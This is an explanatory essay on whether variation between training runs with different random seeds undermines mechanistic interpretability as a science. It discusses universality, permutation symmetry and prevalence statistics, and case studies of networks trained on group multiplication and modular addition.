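# Whether seed-dependent mechanisms undermine mechanistic interpretability as a science

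## What does it mean for a mechanism to depend on the random seed?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers explain a neural network's behavior by finding the internal parts that produce it and working out how they interact. Most of their findings come from case studies of a single trained network. Training the same network again from a different random starting point can produce one that performs equally well but does some of its work with different parts. Mechanisms that change in this way are seed-dependent. Critics ask whether researchers can learn much about other networks, including future ones, from a case study of one. Others answer that individual variation is normal in sciences such as comparative biology, or that explaining the particular network people use is worthwhile in itself.

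### What a seed fixes

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and feeds the network examples in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, a measure of error. A language model is usually trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

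The randomness in training comes mainly from the initial weights and the order of the data. A computer sets both with a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the random seed. Everything else about training (architecture, data, objective and settings) is the recipe. A training run uses one recipe and one seed, and produces one trained network.

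Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) built *PolyPythias*, a collection of models for studying variation between seeds. They trained five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, nine more times each, with the same code, data and settings but a different seed each time. The sizes range from 14 million to 410 million weights. Including the original models, there are ten training runs per size and fifty in all.

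The loss at the end of training barely depends on the seed. Several works vary the two random elements, the initial weights and the data order, separately. One of them, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), reports five runs of a 300-million-weight language model for each setup. The final loss had a standard deviation of about 0.0082 when both elements varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did.

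A small difference between two training runs can grow as training continues. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all noise from training, copied a network partway through, changed the copy slightly and then trained both on identical batches. Changing a single weight reliably led the two copies to different end points when it was done early in training, but not when it was done later. Even fixing the seed does not completely determine the outcome, because graphics processors do not repeat their arithmetic exactly. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that repeating a run with the same seed produced a model almost as different from the original as using a new seed did. "Seed-dependent" is therefore shorthand for dependent on chance variation in a training run, including variation the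 seed does not control.

### Features, circuits and ablation

Developers design the procedure that trains a model but don't specify what the model learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the interpretability researcher to a programmer who reverse-engineers compiled software into readable source code.

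The vocabulary for the recovered "source code" comes largely from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. Sometimes a single neuron represents it, but more generally it corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, which is a weighted combination of the values of the neurons in a layer. The essay's best-known examples are curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular orientation. In a language model, the word "dog" might activate features for "animal" and "pet". A circuit is a connected subset of the network's parts that carries out an identifiable computation. For instance, the curve detectors take their input from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers, through weights arranged along the shape of the curve.

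Later research moved to language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads that move information from some positions in the text to others. The standard example of a language-model circuit uses two of these heads. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with the text "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", split into tokens, which the model should continue with "urs". A previous-token head in an early layer records, at the position of "urs", that the token before it was "D". At the second "D", an induction head in a later layer finds the position with that record and raises the probability of "urs" as the next token. In general, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever followed it.

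Researchers use ablation to check that a part does the job ascribed to it. They remove or overwrite the part while the network runs and see what changes in the network's behaviour. If overwriting the induction head stops the model from continuing repeated sequences, the head was necessary for that behaviour. The result can depend on what replaces the part's output. Setting the output to zero is simple, but it can put the network in a state that never arose in training, and a collapse in performance may then reflect the strange state more than the missing function. Using the part's average output is safer, but the average can also be unnatural. If a part's normal outputs lie around a circle, for example, their average lies at the centre, which no actual input would produce. Some researchers therefore substitute the part's output on a different, comparable text.

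Ablation provides causal evidence, which is stronger than observing that a neuron tends to be active when curves are present. But ablating a part of one network doesn't show whether a network from a second training run would contain the same part.

### The universality claim

In their essay, Olah and colleagues make three claims that they call deliberately speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They call the last claim universality.

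Olah and colleagues described their evidence for universality as anecdotal and left open whether features shared across networks were the exception or the rule. They had seen curve detectors in four image networks of different design. The same four also had high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other. Some of these low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual object images. Olah and colleagues thought that if universality proved false, the research programme would survive but its priorities would change. If universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it was mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that those stopped changing every year.

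The word "analogous" can be read strictly or loosely, and Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, divided the claim into two versions. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that there are underlying principles to discover, but that each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Their experiments on small networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups favoured the weak version.

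If strong universality holds, a careful study of one network also applies to networks that differ only in their seed. If only weak universality holds, the principles carry over, but someone who wants to edit or monitor a second network has to find the relevant parts again. How useful weak universality is also depends on how specific the principles are. "Networks detect simple patterns before complex ones" would apply to almost any network and explain very little.

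### Relabelled parts and different parts

Some differences between training runs mean nothing. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who reports that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14m, the smallest Pythia model, attach adjectives to their nouns. There is no reason to expect the same heads to do this after retraining with another seed, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

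A very small network shows why. Let it have one input x and a hidden layer of two units. Each unit multiplies x by an incoming weight and passes the result through a function r, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The network then multiplies each unit's value by an outgoing weight and adds the two products:

output = v₁ · r(w₁x) + v₂ · r(w₂x)

Suppose unit 1 has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3, and unit 2 has incoming weight −1 and outgoing weight 5. For x = 1 the output is 3 · 2 + 5 · 0 = 6. For x = −2 it is 3 · 0 + 5 · 2 = 10. Swapping the units along with their weights gives unit 1 weights −1 and 5 and unit 2 weights 2 and 3, so every weight in the list changes. The output stays the same for every x, because the swap only reverses the order of a sum. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of n such units has n! equivalent orderings,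 and which one a run reaches depends on its random initial weights.

Attention heads within a layer can also be reordered without changing the function the model computes, because the layer adds up their contributions. Pythia-14m has six layers of four heads, so there are 24 possible orderings per layer and about 191 million for the whole model. A label such as "head 2 in layer 4" therefore identifies a head's position, not what it does.

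*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many changes besides reordering that leave a network's output the same. In the small network above, for example, you can double a unit's incoming weight and halve its outgoing weight without changing the output.

Such symmetries can account for much of the apparent distance between real training runs. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, blended the weights of independently trained models in varying proportions and measured how far the loss of the worst blend exceeded the average loss of the two originals. For two Pythia-160M models the excess was 6.28, so the worst blend was useless as a language model. After they applied transformations that leave each model's function unchanged, the excess fell to 0.18. This does not show that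 the two models have matching circuits, because Li and Shen searched for the transformations that made the blends work best. When they instead aligned the weights by similarity alone, the excess fell only to 6.04.

Other differences remain after any relabelling, such as which layer a part is in. Layer numbers, unlike head numbers, reflect the order of computation. An induction head has to be in a later layer than the previous-token head whose output it uses, but one run might form its induction head in layer 3 and another in layer 5. Runs can also differ in which features they use, as Chughtai and colleagues' networks did while following a common procedure.

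Networks can differ more deeply, in the algorithm they learn. One network might store the answer to every addition problem in its training data, while another learns to add digit by digit and carry. Both would answer the stored problems correctly, but the first would fail on new ones. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what a science of AI would require, cites studies of models near the threshold of acquiring an ability, where training runs fall by chance into clusters that generalise differently and have different internal mechanisms.

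Hidden differences between networks tend to appear on unfamiliar inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that changing the initial weights or the data order had no effect on accuracy for inputs like those in training, but both changes affected accuracy on new kinds of input, and their effects were similar in size.

Disagreement can appear on ordinary test questions too. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of the same size had similar accuracy across seeds, apart from two outlying runs, but often chose different answers. Their agreement at the end of training was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance, since models this small have low confidence in many answers and can choose differently without any meaningful difference in mechanism. Differences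 in behaviour are therefore a reason to look for differences in mechanism, but are not enough to establish them.

### From one network to others

People who say that a finding "generalises" may mean that it holds for another seed of the same training recipe, for a model of another size or architecture, or for models that do not exist yet. Discussions often do not distinguish these meanings. Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers who identify a circuit in GPT-2 Small, a much-studied OpenAI language model from 2019, typically do not know whether it exists in the larger GPT-2 Medium or in GPT-2 Small trained with a different seed.

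Generalisation to another seed is the easiest of these to study. The training recipe defines a population of possible networks, and each run is a random draw from it. Anyone with enough computing power can train more networks and count how often a mechanism appears. But training is expensive, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), the paper behind Trott's post, acknowledges that most models come without versions trained from other seeds.

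Changing a model's size or architecture changes the recipe, and with it the meaning of "the same mechanism". The layers of a six-layer model don't match those of a twenty-four-layer model one to one, so a researcher must decide whether to compare them by absolute depth or by depth as a fraction of the whole. If a circuit appears in one small model but not in one large model, the difference may be due to size or to the large model's seed. Researchers need several runs with different seeds at each size to tell which.

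Future models cannot be sampled. Their recipes will differ from present ones in ways nobody can list in advance, and existing models are a poor guide to the range of possibilities because, as Trott notes, particular research and commercial interests determined which ones got built. A claim about future models therefore needs a reason to think the mechanism will persist, such as an account of why training produces it. Stability across seeds would support such a claim but would not be enough, since a mechanism could appear in every run of one recipe and vanish when the recipe changes.

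Philosophers of science distinguish idiographic inquiry, which seeks to describe and explain an individual case, from nomothetic inquiry, which seeks generalisations that hold across cases. A physician does the first with a single patient, and a physiologist does the second in studying how kidneys work. A circuit diagram can serve either purpose. It is idiographic if it is meant to explain the weights in one copy of GPT-2 Small, and another seed cannot refute it, but if it is meant to explain how language models do something, it is nomothetic and another seed is an obvious test. Biderman and colleagues point out that a study across several seeds already takes the nomothetic side, since it treats whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise to average away.

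## Why would variation between training runs count against interpretability as a science?

If each training run produces its own mechanisms, researchers who want generalisations across networks have a problem. The case against interpretability combines points that several critics make separately:

1. A science produces claims that hold beyond the cases its researchers have examined.
2. Interpretability researchers mostly examine single trained networks.
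3. The mechanisms inside a network vary with the random seed.
4. So interpretability findings say little about networks that nobody has examined, and the field falls short as a science.

The conclusion follows only if mechanisms differ often between runs, and in the respects that researchers report as discoveries. If 99 out of every 100 runs produced the same circuit, a study of one network would be a good guide to the rest, but if every run produced a different circuit, the study would describe only that network. Runs that differ only in how their attention heads are numbered wouldn't support the conclusion.

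The demand for claims that reach "beyond the cases examined" is ambiguous too, because a case can be a network or an input to a network. Olah and colleagues thought that research on circuits could meet the standards of natural science within one network. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights, and that prediction can turn out false. The prediction goes beyond what the researcher has already observed, but it applies only to the network being studied. The critics therefore need the stronger first premise that a science of neural networks must generalise across networks.

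### Artifacts and procedures

An early version of the argument concerned BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Thousands of papers had discussed it, but most published results on such models came from a few publicly released sets of weights. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguished the artifact, meaning one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it. Conclusions drawn from an experiment on the artifact may not hold for the procedure in general.

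To make that question answerable, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new BERT models that differed from one another only in their initial weights and data order. On most tests, the original BERT scored within the range of the new models. But it beat all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than they did at reading comprehension. Slight differences in the training setup may explain part of this. A researcher with only the original model could not have known it was unusual. Each new model took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips, which helps explain why researchers usually reuse a released model. Reuse also makes their studies easier to compare.

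Biderman and colleagues make a similar criticism of interpretability. They take their standard from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who listed scope among the characteristics of a good theory, meaning that its consequences should extend beyond the observations it was designed to explain. In their view, most mechanistic interpretability describes what a finished model computes but doesn't explain why training led it to compute that way. Most studies of circuits also use one model, and often one checkpoint (a copy saved at a single moment in training).

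A description of a finished network can mislead even when it is accurate. For example, some neurons in image networks respond only to a specific class of image, and researchers once saw these selective neurons as promising units of explanation. Later work found that the neurons harmed the network's performance, and then that they were left over from an early stage of training. Researchers had correctly described what the neurons responded to, but the description gave a false impression of the neurons' importance.

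Biderman and colleagues write from within the field. Three of the six also contributed to the survey by Barez and colleagues, which notes recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. Biderman and colleagues count research on how circuits form during training among the most promising work towards a science of AI. Their main success story is induction heads, because researchers have followed them through training and across different settings, and have revised their account of what the heads contribute as evidence came in.

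Their proposed remedy includes studying mechanisms across several settings, including seeds, and so treats seed-specific details as noise. Every science makes such choices. One theory of heat can take temperature as a basic quantity, while a deeper theory explains it as the motion of particles. They argue that people in AI research often make these choices without noticing. The choice can also be a mistake. Suppose half the runs of a recipe memorise sums and the other half learn to carry digits. Averaging over the runs would describe a network that does a bit of both, which may not exist. Counting how many runs do each would preserve this difference between runs.

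Two reviews partly support the premise that researchers examine few networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that the vast majority of research had covered just three families: convolutional image networks, text models based on BERT and text models based on GPT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, classified 140 mechanistic papers and found that most analysed models after training had finished, though a fair number also tracked development. Neither result shows how many seeds a typical study uses, since a researcher could analyse ten finished models from ten seeds. The critics rely on Biderman and colleagues' own reading of the field for that.

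In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ask whether two teams that train the same architecture on the same data would end up with the same attention heads. Their measurements suggest that the answer depends on the layer. They object that studies of isolated heads amount to cherry-picking, because the researchers have not shown that the heads are representative. They also worry about studying models to learn about the world. A medical researcher, for example, might train a model on data about a disease and treat its circuits as clues to the underlying biology. If retraining with another seed gives different circuits, the original ones may have nothing to do with the disease.

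### A different criticism

Bali and colleagues cite a broader attack on the field, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay published online in AI Frontiers. Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly argue that neural networks are complex systems, which people understand better through large-scale patterns than through individual parts. Meteorologists, for instance, do not forecast the weather by following every molecule. The essay does not discuss random seeds or retraining.

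Most of Hendrycks and Hiscott's evidence that findings fail to generalise comes from changing the inputs to a single network. In one of their examples, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern disappeared with a different set of sentences. In another, researchers spent months locating the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight Google DeepMind model, that carried out one task, but those parts did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Both failures could happen even if every seed produced identical circuits, and a circuit could explain one network's behaviour on every input and still be absent from the next training run.

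Hendrycks and Hiscott come closest to addressing seeds when they quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to "operate at the level of most invariances". Following this advice would mean studying the larger pattern if individual neurons change from run to run while that pattern stays the same. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that the neurons taking part in a mechanism fluctuate, and similarly conclude that a claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is made at the wrong level. But they still want researchers to look for mechanisms, at whatever level these remain stable. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather shift effort and resources from mechanistic work to representations, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons.

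### How much can a few training runs show?

Simple probability gives a rough idea of how much a case study reveals about other seeds. Let θ be the share of a recipe's possible training runs that produce some mechanism, such as an induction head. Suppose we start with a uniform prior, meaning that before looking at any network we consider every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

If the share is θ, the probability that n randomly chosen runs all contain the mechanism is θⁿ. After observing n such runs, we should therefore weight each value of θ in proportion to θⁿ. The probability that the share lies below some value t then works out as tⁿ⁺¹. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for t gives a value that the true share exceeds with 95% probability:

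lower bound = 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

With no runs examined, the bound is 0.05. One positive case raises it to the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22, and raises the probability that the next run will contain the mechanism from 1/2 to 2/3. So one case study is some evidence about other seeds, but three-quarters of them could still lack the mechanism.

Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, developed this kind of calculation for psychology and neuroscience, where researchers may test a few people thoroughly and want to know how common an effect is. Their version also allows for false positives, which here would be runs where the test detects a mechanism that isn't there. The table gives the bound under the simple formula, then with a 5% false-positive rate, and finally with a sceptical prior instead of the uniform one. The sceptical prior gives more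 weight to low shares, falling linearly from its maximum at θ = 0 to zero at θ = 1.

| Runs examined, all with the mechanism | Simple formula | 5% false positives | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The answer depends heavily on the prior with one run, but hardly at all with fifty. The figures for one run are only illustrative, because Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022) say in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* that the method can be applied to deep neural networks as well as people, but not to data from a single participant. Nine and fifty runs are both realistic for small models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* used nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, and Bali and colleagues trained fifty runs for each of their smaller architectures.

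If one of the nine runs lacked the mechanism, the simple bound would be 0.61 instead of 0.74. That failure would also refute the claim that every run has the mechanism, which no number of successes could prove.

The calculation assumes that researchers decide what counts as the mechanism before they look for it. In practice, they often discover a circuit in one network and then define the mechanism by what they found there. That network almost certainly meets the definition, so a cautious researcher would leave it out of the count. The share of runs that have the mechanism also depends on how specific the definition is. "Some head attends to the previous token" will be true of more runs than "a head in layer 3 attends to the previous token".

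### From the same recipe to future models

Even if a mechanism appears in all fifty of fifty training runs, that only supports a conclusion about networks produced by that training recipe. The mechanism might depend on a quirk of the training data that all fifty runs share, so they count as a single case when the question is whether it appears under other recipes.

Using the formula again with n = 1 would give a lower bound of 0.22 for the share of recipes that produce the mechanism. That bound would be too generous, because the formula assumes random sampling and developers choose their recipes deliberately. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that future leading models may have new architectures and predicts that they will handle data other than text.

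Training more networks with the old recipe cannot close this gap, but a good theory might. Biderman and colleagues recall a prediction that Charles Darwin made in 1862 after seeing an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. Something had to pollinate the orchid, so Darwin concluded that there must be a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Such a moth was found more than four decades later. Darwin reasoned from what the orchid needed to reproduce, without a sample of moths to generalise from. A comparable theory of how mechanisms form could predict whether an untried recipe will produce a given mechanism.

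### What if universality is false?

Olah and colleagues thought their programme would survive if universality proved false, but with different priorities. They had compared the study of circuits to cell biology, so to explain why, they asked readers to imagine a world where every species' cells had completely different organelles and proteins, or where every animal species had an anatomy unrelated to the others.

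Biologists in that world could still dissect an animal and find out how it worked. But they could not apply what they learned about mouse hearts to dogs, which might not have hearts at all. Olah and colleagues doubted that anyone would seriously study animals other than humans and a few domestic species. Interpretability would narrow to a few important models for the same reason. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons carry over from model to model and researchers have to learn others afresh.

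Olah (2023) writes in *Interpretability Dreams* that, for the individual researcher, universality "changes the value of studying a single model". Each universal feature gives researchers a starting point for understanding models that do not exist yet. Olah expected universality to hold to some extent.

The comparison with species fits differences between architectures or tasks better than differences between seeds. Two runs of the same training recipe are more like siblings. If siblings had unrelated anatomies, there would be no human anatomy to teach, and surgeons would have to map every patient from scratch. Unlike patients, though, neural networks can be copied exactly, so a map of one deployed model applies to every copy until the developer replaces the model.

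### Where the replies disagree with the argument

Some defenders reject the first premise because they think interpretability's aim is to explain particular networks, especially widely used ones. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott accepts that generalisation would not matter if this were the aim, but thinks the field's long-standing interest in universal circuits shows that researchers want general knowledge. This fairly describes what many researchers have hoped for, but it doesn't show that they would be wrong to settle for explaining particular networks.

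The premise that researchers mostly examine single networks is true now, but that could change. Researchers can train more seeds when the models are small. For large models, some hope that software will find the circuits in each new network, so that nobody has to extrapolate from an old one. Trott replies that researchers would then have descriptions of many networks but would still need a theory of how those networks resemble each other. Olah worries that if people rely on AI systems to check whether other AI systems are safe, they need some reason to trust the systems doing the checking.

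Others accept all three premises but deny that the conclusion follows. Biologists generalise about organisms that differ from one another, and interpretability researchers might do the same with trained models. They might also explain why different runs develop different mechanisms. A theory that did this would apply to new runs because it accounted for their differences.

The remaining replies are objections to the premise that mechanisms vary with the seed. Some of the apparent variation may come from the tools for finding features and circuits, which can give different results on the same network. Where networks really do differ, they may differ only in details and follow the same general procedure. Researchers can check this most thoroughly in networks small enough for them to work out the whole computation.

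## What do small networks that have been fully reverse-engineered show?

Researchers have come closest to working out a whole computation in small networks trained on arithmetic. The standard task is modular addition, where numbers wrap around at a fixed modulus, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 7, 3 + 5 = 1, because 8 is one more than 7. With a modulus of 113 there are only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can test every one. They also fully understand the mathematics of the task, so they know what a correct procedure could look like.

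Modular addition belongs to a family of tasks in which a network receives two elements of a group, a and b, and has to name their combination, ab. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which one element changes nothing and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 6 form a group under addition modulo 7. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form the group S₅, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Researchers train the network on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. These networks often memorise the training pairs quickly but get the unseen pairs right only much later, a pattern called grokking.

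### Combining elements by multiplying matrices

In early 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a transformer that added numbers modulo 113 and found that it worked with sines and cosines. Chughtai and colleagues then proposed a procedure that would work for any finite group. It uses what mathematicians call a representation, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the procedure is:

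1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix for the inverse of c, and take the trace (the sum of the entries on the diagonal). The trace is the candidate's score.

When c is the right answer, its inverse undoes ab, so the final product is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. No other matrix in the representation has a larger trace, so the right answer always gets the top score, though others may tie with it. The simplest useful representation of S₅, called the sign, assigns 1 to rearrangements made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. On its own, it can only narrow 120 candidates down to 60. A representation is called faithful if only one element gets the identity matrix, which prevents such ties.

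For modular addition the matrices are rotations. Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and let the number a stand for a rotation through k·a/n of a full turn, where n is the modulus. Multiplying two rotations adds their angles, and the trace works out as

score of c = 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

Nanda and colleagues had found scores of this form, so their result became a special case of the new procedure.

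### An example modulo 7

Suppose one network uses frequency 1, another uses frequency 2, and both have to add 3 and 5 modulo 7. The table gives their scores without the factor of 2, along with those of a third network that uses both frequencies and adds the results.

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
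| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Both | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

All three networks answer 1 and follow the same three steps. But the next-highest-scoring answers are 0 and 2 for the first network, and 4 and 5 for the second. Those are the mistakes to expect if noise made each network err. Someone who had studied only the first network would correctly predict the second one's procedure and answers, but would get its likely errors wrong.

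The last row shows why a network would use several frequencies. Each frequency peaks at the right answer, but they have different runners-up, so adding them together widens the right answer's lead, from 0.38 with one frequency to 1.60 with two.

When the modulus is prime, the frequencies a network uses must depend on chance. Doubling every number modulo 7 renames 1 as 2, 4 as 1, and so on. Every sum remains true after the renaming. For example, 3 + 5 = 1 becomes 6 + 3 = 2. But a network that uses frequency 1 on the new names uses frequency 2 on the old ones. The initial weights for every number are drawn at random in the same way, whatever its name, so training cannot favour frequency 1 over frequency 2. With a prime modulus, some renaming of this kind turns any frequency into any other. Each frequency must therefore turn up equally often over many seeds, and networks that learn only a few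 will differ in which ones they have.

### Which representations the networks learned

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, all rearrangements of five objects (S₅) and of six (S₆), and the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. For each group they trained a transformer and a simple network with one hidden layer, using four seeds for each, for 56 networks in all.

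The S₅ network examined most closely used two representations, the sign and the "standard" one, which consists of 4 × 4 matrices. Of its 128 hidden neurons, 7 were used for the sign representation, 119 for the standard one, and 2 never activated. The traces of these two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. Discarding the remainder lowered the test loss by 70%, so the remainder was mostly noise. Removing the standard representation of the product ab from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

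To test how much chance affected which representations a network learned, they trained the simple network on S₅ with 50 seeds. All representations of S₅ are built from seven basic ones, including a trivial one that assigns 1 to everything. Of the other six, the networks learned the sign and the standard representation most often. They less often learned a second 4 × 4 representation, which is the standard one multiplied by the sign, and two made of 5 × 5 matrices. No network learned the 6 × 6 one. Most networks learned two representations, but some learned more.

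Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer small matrices, which was partly right but didn't explain why some networks learned 5 × 5 matrices when 4 × 4 ones would do, or why one 4 × 4 representation was so much more common than the other. These results led them to favour weak universality over strong. They still thought that a "periodic table" of universal features might exist for real tasks, since a list of representations is a table of this kind. It includes everything a network might use, but it can't be used to predict which of them a given network will use.

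### Matrices or cosets?

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) soon challenged the claim that all the networks share one algorithm. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, they repeated the experiment with 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, whose matrices are just 1 and −1.

They found neurons that sort rearrangements into cosets. Within S₅, the 24 rearrangements that leave object 1 in place form a smaller group. Following all of them with the same rearrangement produces a coset, such as the 24 rearrangements that send object 1 to place 5. A typical neuron adds a number that depends on input a to one that depends on input b. Each number is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which coset its input belongs to. After training, the two numbers cancel if and only if ab sends object 1 to place 5, so if the neuron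 switches on, the network can rule out that coset. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of an object and a place hold is enough to identify any rearrangement.

Much of the earlier evidence also fits the coset account. Stander and colleagues proved that, for the most common kind of coset, counting how many cosets ab and c share gives scores that correlate with the traces. They then altered the networks in ways that should distinguish the two accounts. Accuracy fell to zero when they reversed the sign of the numbers that depend on a, but stayed at 100% when they also reversed those that depend on b, because the two sets still cancelled. They also replaced the hidden layer's usual function, which turns negative numbers into zero, with one that makes them positive. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, even though the networks had never trained with this function. This fits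 the coset account because a neuron only has to signal whether its sum is zero, and the usual function turns half of the nonzero sums into zero.

The mixture of cosets varied with the seed. Every network had a few sign neurons and at least a few of the kind just described, but many also used other subgroups, sometimes with only one or two neurons each. The amount of variation also depends on which account is used. For example, some neurons sort rearrangements by the symmetries of a pentagon. They use different representations in different runs but behave identically, so they would count as different circuits under Chughtai and colleagues' scheme but as the same circuit under the coset scheme.

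### An explanation that holds for half the seeds

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but hadn't explained how the neurons work together. They found that the matrices of the standard representation shuffle five evenly spaced vectors among themselves, as the symmetries of a tetrahedron shuffle its corners, a structure both teams had missed. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons.

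This solved one of Chughtai and colleagues' puzzles. The rarer 4 × 4 representation needs at least ten vectors, and therefore 100 neurons, which would take up most of a hidden layer of 128. The 50 networks learned each representation of S₅ at a rate that tracked the minimum number of vectors it needs, not the size of its matrices. So the seed decides what an individual network learns, but this minimum explains how often networks learn each representation.

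Wu and colleagues also set a stricter test than ablation: a correct explanation of a network should make it possible to prove the network's accuracy without checking every input. They wrote a program that uses the explanation to build an idealised copy of the network, checks the copy on a single input (by symmetry, the result holds for all the others), and calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the copy's. They applied it to 100 networks trained on S₅ with different random starting weights. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but gave no guarantee for about half.

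A proof can fail even when the explanation is right, because the calculation may be too cautious. But when Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of the networks did depart from the explanation. In some, a vector that should have been the same for every neuron in the circuit varied between neurons. Those networks also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. Other networks lacked some of the pairs.

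The looser descriptions of individual neurons from 2023 fitted all 100 networks, whatever the seed, but did not fully explain any of them. The fuller explanation held for about half. A researcher who had studied only one of the networks it fitted would have had no sign that there were others it didn't fit. The coset account on its own never produced a useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset procedure. The effects were in the same direction as before, so passing those tests was weaker evidence for the coset account than it had seemed.

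### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition had its own dispute. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and reported two different algorithms. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. The "clock" adds the two angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described. The "pizza" takes the point midway between a and b, which lies inside the circle, and works out the answer from the slice it falls in. With w = 2πk/n, the scores are:

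clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula reflects how far the midpoint between a and b is from the centre. When a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre, and it is hard to tell which slice it is in. For instance, 4 + 4, 0 + 1 and 3 + 5 all equal 1 modulo 7. With frequency 1, the clock formula gives the right answer a score of 1 for all three sums, while the pizza formula gives it 1, 0.90 and 0.62. Using several circles with different frequencies compensates for the low scores.

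Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in transformers whose attention was fixed to weight both inputs equally. When they isolated a single circle in one of these networks, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in scores and the clock formula for about 75%. A transformer with ordinary, learned attention appeared to use the clock algorithm. As the proportion of learned attention increased, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more learned attention before they switched. The difference between the two algorithms therefore comes mainly from how the networks were set up, and only secondarily from their seeds.

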